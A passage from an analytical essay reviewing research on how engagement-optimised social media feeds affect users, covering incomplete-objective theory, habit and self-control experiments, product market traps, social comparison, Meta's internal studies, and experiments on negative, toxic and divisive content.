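Kleinberg and colleagues consider an objective that omits one quantity, the user's benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The designer gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine maximises it.

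Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the designer's utility eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The second is that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. How far it must be able to fall depends on the chosen level.

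Diminishing returns make the first condition plausible. If each extra unit of viewing time adds less to the designer's utility per unit of resources used, extra viewing eventually becomes worth less than what it displaces. The machine keeps increasing viewing time anyway, because its objective doesn't include the displaced attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and resources are limited so that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and quality of engagement. If the feed starts with 1 each for these two and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and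 engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. The system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

The theorem predicts disaster only under certain conditions, though people sometimes read it as applying to any proxy. The machine has to pursue the same objective indefinitely, whereas companies revise theirs, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. Users also have to be unable to leave. In the Kleinberg model they can leave, so anyone who foresees a loss can avoid it. The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes, so it can't show whether today's feeds are still on the way up to 20 or already on the way down.

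The theorem also measures losses to the designer. It fits a company well if the company cares about its users' wellbeing but can't measure it. If the company cares only about revenue and engagement, its objective includes everything the company wants. Users may still suffer, but from a conflict of interest, which the theorem doesn't address.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the decline. If the machine has to hold every attribute the objective doesn't mention constant, any gain on the objective is a real gain. The designer can also keep replacing the objective with one that mentions whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. Tech companies do step in often, but they also have to notice what has become scarce, and a company that tracks viewing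 time daily but never measures wellbeing would update the wrong weights in its objective.

### Self-control and habit

In a 2020 experiment, first reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether impulse drives much of people's actual use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

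Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. The experiment had a separate treatment for each.

To test for habits, the researchers paid a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. If people had no habits, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

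To test for self-control problems, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override one. Using the tool was optional and unrewarded, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

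A defender of revealed preference can't easily dismiss these limits, because setting one is also a choice. Someone who caps Instagram at thirty minutes on Monday would choose to keep scrolling on Tuesday evening. These choices reveal conflicting preferences, and an analyst has to decide which one represents the person's interests. Allcott and colleagues give priority to the choice made in advance.

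They then used an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a reduction of 31%. This is more than double the effect of the limits alone, because scrolling less today weakens the habit and so reduces the desire to scroll tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to incentives, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

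Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed that suits one user may therefore be a serious problem for another, even if both spend the same amount of time on it.

Participants predicted their app use fairly accurately. The comparison group underestimated its use over the following three weeks by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. In the wedding video example, someone who underestimated the length of their visits by 4% would keep opening the app until visits reached 13.5 items instead of 13, for a net loss of only 0.14. Errors of this size can't turn a valuable product into a very harmful one. But the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use, and people without a reminder may predict less accurately.

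Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. That is less than half the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to its users. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people keep most of the benefit of social media despite overusing it. The effects on wellbeing were also modest. People in the paid group reported an improvement of 0.09 SD, about the same as in one study of deactivating Facebook.

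The experiment is several years old, and short videos have become much more prominent since then. Participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The 31% figure also includes web browsing, so it doesn't measure social media alone.

The researchers varied how long people used the apps but didn't change the apps themselves, which is the main gap for anyone interested in ranking. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise engagement, but only the first makes users better off. Applying this distinction would help fill the gap. For example, an experiment could let people choose a day in advance whether to have autoplay on or off, and record what they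 chose.

### Collective traps

Even people with perfect foresight and self-control might end up worse off, because one person's use affects others. A student who dislikes TikTok may join because everyone else at the university is on it and being left out is worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

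The idea undermines the usual estimates of consumer surplus, which measure how much someone would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. If the person demands a high price because leaving would cut them off from their friends, the estimate counts this as a benefit of the platform, even though nobody would be cut off if the platform didn't exist.

To separate the two, the economists ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, which they summarise in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a cash offer at random, and a student would receive it only if their answers implied that they would accept it. The average answers among current users were:

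| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Both platforms are valuable by the standard measure in the first row, and about 90% of users gave a positive value. Yet the average user would also pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. The average user with a TikTok account is $24 worse off than they would be on a campus without TikTok. Keeping the account is still sensible, because deleting it while their friends stayed would leave them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79.

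Students without accounts were even keener on a general shutdown, and 83% of those not on TikTok would pay something to have it shut down for everyone. This is direct evidence that platforms make people who don't use them worse off. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social features, and only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without it.

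*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), an article from the Australian university UNSW, describes later theoretical work on how such a trap forms. People who like the platform join first. As it grows, staying away puts people at a greater disadvantage, until even "resistors" who dislike it sign up. The researchers compare this to parties that people don't want to attend but feel obliged to because others are going. Influential people, whether celebrities or people known only on one campus, can start the process.

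The evidence for a trap is less consistent than the averages suggest. By the price measure, 60% of TikTok users would rather have the platform off on their campus, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% by the price measure and 57% in the survey. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals. Still, some students may want a month's break shared with classmates but not the permanent end of TikTok. The $6 for Instagram is also small.

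College students probably depend more on knowing what their peers are doing than most adults do, so the result may not apply to a retired couple who use Facebook to see their grandchildren. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they founded Nomo, a company that helps groups of people take time off social media together.

Traps and habits may reinforce each other. If a student scrolls and posts more than they intended, the platform becomes a little harder for their friends to avoid, and the friends then form habits too. Allcott and colleagues point out that their 31% estimate leaves out this effect.

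A trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who stay away, since doing so can gain them users. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X hides full threads. They suggest that feeds and notifications may likewise favour whatever people would most hate to miss, but their experiment didn't test this. A feed that listed friends' posts chronologically could trap people too, because anyone without an account would still be left out of the conversation.

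## How social comparison feeds engagement

Fear of missing out keeps many students on Instagram, where they also see how they compare with others. Festinger (1954), in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they prefer objective tests when they can get them. A runner can use a stopwatch, but no instrument measures whether someone is attractive or well liked, so people compare themselves with others instead.

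Upward comparison means comparing oneself with people who seem better off. It can inspire someone who thinks "I could be like that", which psychologists call assimilation, or make the gap more painful, which they call contrast. Gerber and colleagues reviewed more than 60 years of this research in 2018, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* summarises their results. They found that people mostly choose to compare upward and usually respond with contrast. Assimilation occurred only when experimenters primed people for it, and even then it was weak.

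Critics of feeds often fail to separate the claim that social comparison makes people feel worse from the claim that it makes them use the feed more. The argument that engagement optimisation harms people through comparison needs both, because tuning a feed for engagement would favour comparison only if it increased use, and that might be harmless if comparison didn't make people feel worse. The evidence that comparison makes people feel worse is much better than the evidence that it increases use.

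### Why a feed supplies so much upward comparison

People choose what to post, and they share holidays more readily than domestic arguments. This skew towards the positive can be modest. *Social Comparison and Facebook* (Burke, Cheng and de Gant, 2020) cites an earlier study of Facebook posts that people had labelled with a feeling, in which 57% were positive and 43% negative.

Burke and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, also describe a "Like paradox" that would arise even if everyone posted honestly. If 90% of users have 100 friends, the other 10% have 1,000, and 5% of a person's friends like each post, then most users get 5 likes per post. But popular people appear in ten times as many friend lists, so they make up just over half of all the entries in those lists. The average friend has 574 friends and gets about 29 likes per post. Most people therefore see friends who are more popular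 than they are.

Ranking adds to this, because a system that looks for posts people will like tends to pick posts that many people have already liked. Celebrities benefit most. Euronews (2021) reported an internal finding that celebrities supplied almost half of what people saw on Instagram. In another internal study, teenage girls saw five posts from top accounts for every post from a friend.

Like counts make approval a public number, and filters that smooth skin or slim a face raise the standard for everyone else's photographs. One study found that Facebook users made about three comparisons in 20 minutes, while an older study of everyday life found about one a day. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap.

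### Does comparison lower mood?

In a 2014 experiment on social comparison, Vogel and colleagues showed some participants the invented profile of an attractive, fit and healthy person and showed others a much less enviable one. Those who saw the enviable profile reported lower self-esteem afterwards. Midgley and colleagues had people browse their own accounts and report how each post affected them. The small negative effects added up, and by the end of the session participants' self-esteem, mood and life satisfaction had fallen.

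*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* pools 48 articles reporting experiments on 7,679 people. The average effects, in a unit close to the standard deviation, were:

| Outcome | Effect of upward comparison |
|---|---|
| All outcomes together | −0.24 |
| Body image | −0.31 |
| Mental health | −0.21 |
| Self-esteem | −0.21 |
| Subjective wellbeing | −0.19 |

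An effect of −0.24 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. That is more than twice the size of the improvement in wellbeing that Allcott and colleagues got by paying people to cut their use for three weeks. But the experiments mostly measured reactions to material that researchers picked to provoke comparison, usually idealised pictures of bodies, and a real feed mixes such pictures with news and jokes. Some of the experiments also used a comparison group that looked at someone worse off. If that cheered people up, the difference between the groups overstates the harm from looking at someone better off.

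It is also unclear how long the effects last. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (2021) combines studies that followed people over time and puts the correlation between social media use and body image at −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. That figure covers social media use in general, though, and heavy users don't all look at the same things.

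Gerber's review found no significant effect of comparison on mood or self-esteem, which is a further reason for caution. Photographs of bodies may hurt more than the tasks and test scores psychologists had used for much of the previous 60 years, but this is a guess.

### Inspiration, and who compares most

Some people do find comparison inspiring. In a survey of 1,000 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds, the teenagers reported more positive than negative emotions from comparing themselves with others on social media. Feelings can also be mixed. Burke and colleagues found that one in five people they surveyed could recall seeing a Facebook post in the previous two weeks that made them feel worse about their own lives. Of these, 31% felt very or extremely happy for the person who posted it, and only 45% wished they hadn't seen it. A feed that removed every such post would hide many that people want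 to see, including news of friends' engagements and new babies.

The same survey covered 37,729 people in 18 countries, and the researchers linked their answers to Facebook's records of their activity over the previous four weeks. About 41% said they rarely or never compared themselves with others on Facebook, while 7.5% said they did so often or always. Teenagers scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than adults on social comparison. Women and men did not differ overall, although much earlier research, mostly in Western countries, had found that women compare more.

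People who saw more cheerful posts, or more posts with at least 20 likes, compared themselves with others more. Seeing these posts may prompt comparison, but people prone to comparison may also choose popular, cheerful friends. Burke and colleagues think both happen, but their data can't separate the two effects.

Daily diaries help a little, because they compare each person with themselves on other days. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (Irmer and Schmiedek, 2026) followed 200 German children aged 10 to 14 for two weeks. The children were in a worse mood on days when they felt that others were prettier, happier or more popular. On average, their mood was no worse on days when they used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more, although some children's moods did track their social media use.

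The children could have made these comparisons in the classroom as easily as on a phone. *Daily Bi-directional effects of women's social media-based appearance comparisons* describes a study by Fardouly and colleagues that distinguished the two settings. The study followed 146 female undergraduates and found that upward comparisons on social media were associated with more appearance dissatisfaction than comparisons in person. But a bad mood may lead to a comparison as well as result from one. Only the experiments rule this out, and they cover short periods.

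### Meta's surveys of comparison and body image

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from Instagram's internal research, part of the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted the best-known line, from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

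Facebook, as Meta was then called, replied that the slide's headline was misleading. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) explained that the figure covered only girls who had said they were struggling with body image. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about it and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues listed, including loneliness, anxiety and eating problems, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

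The sample was also small. The survey reached 22,410 people in six countries but randomly assigned them different questions. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points on the one-in-three figure, so chance could explain why more girls answered "worse" than "better".

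Another slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. The finding came from focus groups with 40 teenagers chosen because they were already struggling. Facebook wrote in its notes on those slides that its methods were not suited to studying causes.

Instagram's later surveys were large enough that the complaint about small samples doesn't apply to them. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper, lists all 19 internal studies in the disclosure with their methods. One surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with that of people on Instagram, and 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. Among all respondents, the figures were 33% and 26%. These numbers are more reliable than the famous slide and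 arguably more worrying, though they still only measure what people believe Instagram does to them.

In another survey, researchers matched the answers of about 100,000 people in nine countries to what each person had seen. People who had seen more fashion posts, selfies, celebrities and posts with high like counts reported more negative comparison. Those who had seen more of celebrities' Stories, which disappear after a day and tend to be less polished, reported less. A Facebook spokesman told reporters that people with low levels of comparison often saw the same celebrities too. NDTV reports that he attributed this to the celebrities' enormous followings.

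In March 2021 the researchers proposed showing people fewer celebrity posts about fashion, beauty and relationships and more posts from close friends. It is uncertain whether this would have helped. Instagram's data linked appearance comparison mainly to top accounts, but Burke and colleagues had found that seeing more of close friends made no difference to comparison on Facebook. One of the researchers' coworkers also objected, asking whether the lives of the "top 0.1%" weren't the reason teenagers came to Instagram. A former executive said, "People use Instagram because it's a competition."

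### Does comparison raise use?

If the executive was right, comparison is part of the company's product. People who are unsure where they stand may return to check their likes or look at a rival's profile. Burke and colleagues found that people who compared more spent a larger share of their time on profiles, including their own. But a one SD difference in total time on Facebook was associated with only a 0.02 SD difference in comparison, a very weak relationship that could run in either direction.

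People may also post to win approval, which gives others more to look at. But comparison can reduce engagement too. In Instagram's research, 37% of teenagers said they had abandoned a post partly for fear of getting too few likes or comments, and some deleted posts that did badly.

Finally, people may linger on content that hurts them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommender systems learn to favour such content. People are quick to look at those with high status, so idealised bodies and lifestyles attract engagement. The system then shows more of them, and users' engagement gives it more of the same data. The argument is plausible, but Lerman doesn't test it. Supporting it would take evidence that people not only look at beautiful strangers but also stay longer because they compare themselves with them, rather than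 because they enjoy the photographs.

### Trials of hidden like counts

Instagram came closest to testing whether visible rank raises use. In a trial called Project Daisy, which ran from 14 November to 25 December 2019, it hid the like counts on other people's posts from 12% of its monthly users. Authors could still see their own counts. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* gives the results, with margins of error:

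| Measure | Change with like counts hidden |
|---|---|
| Time spent on the app | −0.29% (± 0.24) |
| Sessions | −0.28% (± 0.21) |
| Likes given | −1.16% (± 0.32) |
| Comments | −2.13% (± 0.70) |
| New follows | −0.99% (± 0.44) |
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) |

Visible like counts raise use only slightly. For someone who spends an hour a day on Instagram, 0.29% is about ten seconds a day. Among teenagers, likes and comments fell by similar amounts, but any change in time spent was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of people posting did not measurably change either, which is some evidence against the idea that public like counts drive people to post.

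Even the ten-second drop in use may have little to do with comparison, because people also use like counts to find good posts. One user told Instagram's researchers that they would normally scroll past a meme but might stop to read it if it had a hundred thousand likes. Users in the trial found it harder to see which posts were popular, and that alone could explain the drop.

The trial also included surveys of roughly 2,700 younger users in each group. After seven weeks, those with hidden counts compared their likes with other people's less often, scoring 2.44 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also cared slightly less about their own likes. But the two groups reported feeling about equally good while looking at their feeds, scoring 3.51 with hidden counts and 3.52 without. With groups of this size, the survey could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.08 standard deviations,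 but not a large one.

The Harvard paper nevertheless credits the trial with positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing. The evidence is that teenagers who had tried hiding like counts were more likely to say it would make Instagram better for them and for others. That is a reason to offer the option, but it doesn't mean they felt better. Instagram's staff read the results the same way and told Zuckerberg that overall wellbeing had not changed.

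A smaller trial on Facebook in Australia gave similar results. Sessions fell by 0.45%, and any change in revenue was too uncertain to detect.

The trial hid like counts but not photographs, so it tested only one source of comparison. It still suggests that like counts matter less than their critics or Instagram's sales staff might have feared.

Instagram's researchers called the case for hiding like counts "a judgment call". Managers considered blocking the change because it failed commercial targets, while supporters argued that it would please the press and parents. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an option that users had to switch on. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes a settlement in which Meta agreed to hide like counts for teenagers by default and to bar some cosmetic-surgery filters.

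### What dissatisfied teenagers see

In a more recent study, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually sampled the content those teenagers had seen over three months. Reuters disclosed the study in October 2025, in a report that Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

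The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content than the rest did (10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3%). The category is broad and includes posts that judge body types, touch on disordered eating, or prominently show someone's chest, buttocks or thighs. When other sensitive material was also counted, such as posts about suffering or risky behaviour, the shares were 27% and 13.6%. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule-breaking, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content.

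Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish whether these posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for them. Even if teenagers were looking for the posts, the recommender system could still have played a part. An earlier internal note warned that users who sought out eating-disorder content would get more of it over time. If a girl pauses on a photograph because it upsets her, a system that learns from viewing time may treat the pause as interest. The study didn't separate what teenagers searched for from what Instagram recommended, so it can't show how often this happens.

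Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram. If Meta made a cut like this for a random half of teenagers first, it could find out whether the content makes them feel worse and whether it keeps them scrolling.

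## How anxiety and anger keep people scrolling

Outside researchers have tested the effect of hostile posts by hiding them from a random group of users. In the first experiment, people who no longer saw these posts spent less time on Facebook, which supports the idea that hostility keeps people scrolling. In a later experiment, the group that no longer saw them reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the comparison group, so it is hard to claim that people would feel better without hostile posts.

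Anger and anxiety could increase use in at least two ways. People may respond more to content that alarms or offends them, and a recommender system trained on their responses will show them more of it. People who are already anxious may check their phones more often, whatever the feed contains. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a study of what people click may not show how they feel.

### Negative headlines

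Upworthy, a news website famous for clickbait, tested several headlines for each story by showing them to randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, which covered 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They counted the words in each headline that a standard dictionary lists as negative, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

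These effects are small. Visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so an extra negative word added about 3 clicks per 10,000 views. A headline's length mattered more than twice as much as its negativity. Still, even readers of Upworthy, which presented itself as a source of positive news, clicked more on negative headlines.

All the headlines in each trial led to the same story, so differences between stories can't explain the result. But editors wrote the headlines, and one containing "awful" may also have been vaguer or more intriguing than its rivals. The evidence that some headlines cause more clicks is therefore stronger than the evidence that negative words are the reason.

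Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, also reported that Upworthy probably failed to randomise some of its trials properly between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a server cache that gave everyone the same headline until the cache expired. The problem affects 22% of the trials, but when Robertson and colleagues left these out, their results barely changed. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used two large language models to assess the meaning of the headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer clicks.

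The results for particular emotions were mixed. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words linked to anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only those linked to sadness did. Words linked to fear slightly reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for private reading. The trials measured clicks but not mood, and the researchers warn that people who prefer negative headlines don't necessarily feel worse while reading them.

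### Moral outrage and sharing

Much of the research on sharing concerns moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. In 2017 Brady and colleagues studied more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that tweets were retweeted about 20% more for each such word they contained.

In 2021, Burton, Cruz and Hahn re-examined the claim that moral-emotional words increase retweets. They found that a model based on these words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Van Bavel pooled the available studies and still found a positive association between moral-emotional words and sharing on average, though it was smaller than the one reported in 2017. In the Upworthy trials, headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks.

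Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side got more shares on Facebook and Twitter. The researchers describe their findings as correlational, so the word "drives" in the title overstates them. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports a similar pattern for news stories.

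People who post angrily may simply have followers who enjoy sharing angry posts. Researchers can only find out whether hostility itself raises engagement by changing how much of it people see.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this without help from the platforms. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what people saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It then hid toxic text from a random group for six weeks without telling them. The researchers defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might well make someone leave the discussion. The extension hid any text that its classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which came to 7% of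 posts, comments and replies.

The group that had posts hidden from their feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Posts that people expect to drive others out of a discussion therefore seem to keep users on the site.

People's own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. But people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so their total time online may not have fallen. A company that hid toxic posts could lose business to its rivals without reducing the total time its users spend online.

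This is causal evidence about use, but no group in the experiment had random posts hidden, so part of the drop could have come from disturbing a feed the platform had already tuned for engagement. To check, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. The researchers attribute this to curiosity.

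The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found a post with swearing more entertaining than a clean version. People can therefore open the comments out of enjoyment or something closer to morbid curiosity.

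### Did people feel better without toxic posts?

A second experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), measured mental health directly. It used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit during the 2024 US election campaign and again in 2025. This time the extension also hid random posts at a similar rate for half of the comparison group. In the treated group, toxic content fell from almost 8% of what people saw to nearly nothing.

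After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression in the treated group had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This was a rise of about 1 point on the 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition, which was about 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, which suggests that the toxicity of the hidden posts mattered, not just the disruption.

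The researchers think that hiding toxic posts also left people with less company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, while anger and fear of missing out barely changed. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and much less among those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. When a toxic political post clearly favoured one party, it was usually the participant's own, so hiding toxic posts meant that a committed Democrat saw fewer posts from angry Democrats.

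There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The main analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout rates were similar in each group. The loneliness figure comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added the question late. The effect is also larger than the 0.09 SD improvement in one study of people who gave up Facebook for four weeks. It would be odd, though not impossible, for changing a small part of the feed to have a larger effect than quitting the platform.

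Other experiments also had less alarming results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,256 people used X with a changed feed for ten days before the 2024 election. Participants who saw fewer posts with antidemocratic content reported less anger and sadness, though only temporarily, while those who saw more reported more negative emotions. An angry post can upset someone briefly without causing depression, and the same person might miss the argument if it disappeared for six weeks. These experiments measured different things over different periods, so both sets of results could be right.

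### Less hostile feeds don't always lose users

Reducing hostility does not always reduce use. When Facebook stopped giving points for the angry-face emoji, users remained as active as before. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings, four designed to reduce political hostility and one to improve knowledge of the news. With all five combined, time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, and there was no effect on wellbeing.

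What replaces the hostile posts may matter. Several of those rankings promoted or added constructive posts, whereas the toxic-content experiment only removed posts. The largest drop in use comes from Kalra (2024), a trial with 5 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, in which some users got randomly chosen posts instead of a ranked feed. They saw 27% less hateful content about minorities, and their use of the app fell by 35%. But they also lost the other benefits of personalisation, including the songs and jokes they liked, so the trial can't show how much of the drop, if any, was due to seeing less hate.

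### What Twitter's ranking added

Even if hostile posts attract engagement, a feed that ranks by engagement may not favour them much, because other posts, such as wedding photographs, attract it too. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured hostile posts in practice. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

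| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by readers | +0.09 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

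The ranked feed raised all four emotions, although Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to an app that cheers them up. The gap in anger was larger for political tweets, at 0.75 SD for the anger that the tweets' authors expressed and 0.37 SD for the anger that readers felt. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

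The last two rows of the table, which bear most directly on misalignment, show that people slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall but liked its political choices less than the latest political tweets. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. In politics at least, the ranking seems to have favoured what held people's attention over what they said they wanted.

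The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their roughly twenty. It had less anger, anxiety and sadness than the ranked feed, and more happiness. It also had less political hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Following people's explicit preferences may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to people they disagree with.

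Because the same people rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. This makes the audit good evidence about what the ranking selected and how people reacted to single tweets. It is weaker evidence about mood in ordinary use, since people don't normally answer a questionnaire after every tweet, and it didn't measure use at all. Twitter's ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that people didn't follow, which could explain some of the difference between the feeds. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

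Replies may help explain why the ranking went wrong on politics. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in the users' feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30). Among those posts, however, X tended to promote ones that ran slightly against the users' values (−0.15).

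People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values. The weights X published in 2023 heavily favoured replies, so the ranking may have promoted posts that people wanted to argue with. This fits Nikita Bier's account of ragebait on X. The effect on ranking is still a hypothesis, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test it. Replies made up only about 7% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the data, and in a repeat of the study the mismatch appeared for Democrats but not for Republicans.

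### Fear of missing out and checking for relief

Anxiety could also raise use directly, even if the feed contained nothing upsetting. Fear of missing out is the worry that other people are having rewarding experiences without you. Przybylski and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire on this fear in 2013 and found that people who scored higher also used social media more. In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist.

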